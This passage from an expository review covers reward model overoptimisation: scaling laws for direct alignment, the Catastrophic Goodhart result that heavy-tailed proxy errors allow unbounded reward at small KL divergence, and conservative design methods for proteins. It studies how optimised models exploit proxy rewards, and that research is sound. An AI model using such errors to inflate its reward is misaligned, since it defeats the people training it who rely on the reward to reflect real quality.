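At a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 5, using four proxies instead of one would raise the gold score from 3.4 to 4.8. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same for every new proxy and that the distances can be added together. Neither assumption was tested by retraining proxies in this way.

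### What later experiments add

Some methods train a language model directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too. The paper uses GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score, and the curve for reinforcement learning fits these preferences with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only shortcut.

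Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend the theory to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M comparisons. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, the gain in average true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

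where K is the KL divergence. The first limit, σ√(2K), is the familiar cost of moving the mean of a bell curve, and it explains the square root in the measured curves. The second comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

The bound suggests that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, log(pM) is 8 nats, which is about the KL divergence of best-of-8,000 sampling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 2.3 nats.

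They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same sampled answers to approximate the tilted distribution. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score was nearly linear in √log M. A linear fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation with error-free labels, and about 95 to 96% when noise had reversed a third of them.

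The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M. The two fitted equally well for the smallest proxy, while √log M fitted better for the larger ones. The difference matters little in practice because both grow very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

This work explains the rise of the gold score better than its fall. The proxy in the theory is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it further would neither help nor do harm. The score falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong. The experiments also didn't retrain a language model or use human labels, so they don't test the curve for reinforcement learning.

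### When a small KL divergence allows unlimited reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model with a small KL divergence can be unsafe if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors, although the measured curves suggest otherwise. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e⁻ᵗˣ with t > 0. If U is heavy-tailed under the pretrained model, there are retrained models with an arbitrarily high average U and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

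The proof constructs such a model:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all texts with a proxy reward above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t.
3. Scale down the probabilities of all other texts equally.

The texts above the threshold now contribute at least t · c/t = c to the average reward, however large t is. If P is their original probability, the KL divergence is approximately

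(c/t) · log(c/(t · P)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero. The table gives the divergence in nats for c = 10 and three kinds of tail. In every cell, the average reward rises by about 10 or more.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Power law, P = t⁻³ | Exponential, P = e⁻ᵗ | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
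| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

Under the power law, the model can get the same gain in proxy reward from rarer and more extreme errors while diverging less from the pretrained model. At t = 10,000, only one answer in 1,000 exploits the proxy. If the true value V is light-tailed, its average returns to the pretrained level as the divergence goes to zero, even when the proxy reward is made arbitrarily high.

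A Gaussian reward can be raised with less KL divergence than the Gaussian column shows. Shifting the whole bell curve by 10 standard deviations takes 50 nats. But no method can raise the average reward that far with a small divergence, and Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for a light-tailed reward, a limit on the KL divergence also limits that average.

Heavy tails also undermine the guarantees of a KL penalty. The normalising constant Z of the tilted distribution is the average of exp(U/β), which is infinite for a heavy-tailed U. The tilted distribution then doesn't exist, so no fixed optimum limits how far training can go.

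The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case the true value might grow too. They consider the harmful outcome more likely when developers cap the KL divergence, because making the errors more extreme then raises the reward without increasing the divergence.

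### Light tails and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues show that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true value of the optimal model grow without limit.

The error's independence from the true value V matters as much as light tails. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard bell curve, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The proxy is correct on average for every value of V, and no tail is heavy. But an error of at least 8 is only 4 standard deviations from zero, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, while a true value of at least 8 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The answers with the highest scores are therefore almost all mediocre ones with a large error. As selection gets stricter, the average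 true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but an answer with a true value near 1 needs a smaller error to reach the same score, so strict selection favours true values near 1.

To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two public reward models: a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic starting point than a chat model's answers.

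Sampling 16,000 texts can't reveal errors that occur once in a million, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored about 2.2, and the chat model gave it a log-likelihood of about −1,340. A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from the chat model of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. It would gain far more for the same divergence by giving only the best one in 600,000 of its ordinary answers. A more powerful search might still find sequences that score high enough to justify the divergence.

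If these reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the scores fell because the proxy's error and the true value depend on each other. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation, since a proxy that fails on unfamiliar kinds of text makes errors that depend on the answer.

A reward with an upper limit rules out the heavy-tailed case. If the reward lies between 0 and B, its average can rise by at most B, so the earlier limit on drift becomes B/β. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order. Since Z is at least 1, no single text can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely. At B = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000, the same cap as best-of-22,000 sampling. But capping a reward discards information when extreme values are real. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a trading program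 no longer distinguishes a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Limiting drift in protein design

In protein design, the reward usually comes from a predictor, a model trained on laboratory measurements to estimate a property such as how brightly a protein fluoresces. Experiments can show that a hacked design performs worse than predicted, but they are slow and expensive, so designers want to avoid such failures before they make the protein. They can limit how far the generator drifts from known sequences or lower the predictor's estimates for unfamiliar sequences.

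Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, limit the generator's drift. They start from a generator p trained on known sequences, and aim for its distribution conditioned on the predicted property exceeding a high threshold. Almost no sequence from p would pass that threshold at first, so the algorithm raises it gradually:

1. Draw sequences from the current generator q, which is p in the first round.
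2. Set the threshold to a high percentile of their predicted values, without ever lowering it.
3. Give each sequence x a weight of p(x)/q(x), multiplied by the predicted probability that x passes the threshold.
4. Retrain q on the weighted sequences, and return to step 1.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) penalises drift by lowering the weight of sequences that q produces more often than p did. If q produces a sequence 100 times as often as p did, and the sequence has a 90% chance of passing, its weight is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. A sequence that q and p produce equally often has a weight of 0.3, even with only a 30% chance of passing.

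The generator in their experiments is a variational autoencoder, which turns a random latent vector into a sequence. The exact likelihood of a sequence is intractable, but they show that the weights remain correct if the algorithm instead uses the joint probability of the sequence and its latent vector.

To compare the methods, a statistical model fitted to a real dataset of fluorescent proteins supplied the "true" fluorescence of every design. The predictors and the generator were trained on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the dataset, so that good designs would lie well outside the training data. Three of the eight methods did not use the original generator after they had started, and their designs had high predicted fluorescence but much lower true fluorescence. Conditioning by adaptive sampling produced the brightest designs of the eight, according to the simulated truth.

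One of the competing methods, developed for molecules by Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues, is closely related to noise optimisation. They train a variational autoencoder, predict a property from the latent vector, and change that vector by gradient steps before decoding it. According to Brookes and colleagues, the published code also constrained the latent vector in ways not reported in the original paper, so Brookes and colleagues tested the method both with and without these constraints.

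The sequences used to train p determine what the drift limit protects against. Training p on the predictor's training data keeps designs in the region where the predictor is likely to be accurate. Using proteins known to fold stably instead keeps designs realistic, but the predictor's training data may contain nothing like them. Brookes and colleagues used the predictor's training data.

### Limiting the predictor's optimism

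Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, leave out the generator and change the predictor. During training, they repeatedly take a known design and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current predictor, which finds a design that the predictor probably overrates. Training then minimises

squared error on known designs / 2 + α · (average prediction for the ascended designs − average prediction for known designs).

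The second term lowers the scores of designs an optimiser would find, while keeping the scores of known designs from falling with them. New designs are created by starting from the best known one and running another 50 steps. With a large enough α and under assumptions about how smooth the functions are, the average prediction for the ascended designs provably doesn't exceed their average true value. Individual designs can still be overrated, and running more than 50 steps may lead to designs that training never covered.

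The method had the best average normalised score over seven design tasks, at 0.985 compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. Its advantage was clearest in robot design and control, but the penalty made little difference on biological sequences.

| Method | Protein fluorescence | DNA binding | Ribosome loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the dataset | 0.789 | 0.439 | 0.593 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.864 | 0.977 | 0.695 |
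| Gradient ascent, lowest of several predictors | 0.864 | 0.984 | 0.696 |
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 0.865 | 0.927 | 0.694 |
| Conservative objective models | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.699 |

The differences in the last two columns are mostly within the variation between runs. On the protein task, very different methods reach almost the same score, so that score may be close to the test's maximum.

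For each method, the table also reports only the true score of the best of 128 proposed designs, so a method could produce 127 useless designs and still look successful. That may not matter to a laboratory that can test all 128, but one that can test only five needs to know how often the designs fail.

### Combining both limits

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces BRAID, which penalises both the predictor's optimism and the generator's drift. It retrains a diffusion model to maximise

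average of (r̂(x) − ĝ(x)) − α · (sum of the KL divergences of all denoising steps),

where r̂ is the predicted property and ĝ is large where the prediction is uncertain. The sum includes a term for the starting noise, whose distribution the method also adjusts. This avoids the bias that fixed starting noise causes, so the optimum is the tilted distribution for the cautious reward r̂ − ĝ.

One way to obtain r̂ − ĝ is to train several predictors on resampled versions of the data and use the lowest prediction. If three predictors give one design 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, its score is the lowest, 0.2. A design with predictions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.5 and ranks higher, although its average is lower.

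The two penalties address different failures. All the predictors may overrate the same unfamiliar design because they were trained on overlapping data, and the KL penalty makes such a design less likely. The pretrained generator may also often produce designs of a kind that has few measurements. The KL penalty does not discourage these designs, but the predictors will probably disagree about them, so the disagreement penalty will lower their scores.

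Taking the lowest of several predictions may not be better than averaging them. In Trabucco and colleagues' seven tasks, gradient ascent had a normalised score of 0.829 when it used the lowest prediction and 0.852 when it used the average. Both did better than a single predictor, so much of the benefit may come from having several predictors rather than from taking the lowest prediction.

The protein tests in Brookes and colleagues' paper and Trabucco and colleagues' benchmark both use a fitted model's output as the true value. Brookes and colleagues chose a different type of model for this than for their predictors, to make shared errors less likely, but they fitted both to the same laboratory dataset. If a design is unlike anything in that dataset, the simulated true value is also an extrapolation. A protein that would fail to fold could then score well on both models, and only a laboratory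 test would reveal the failure.
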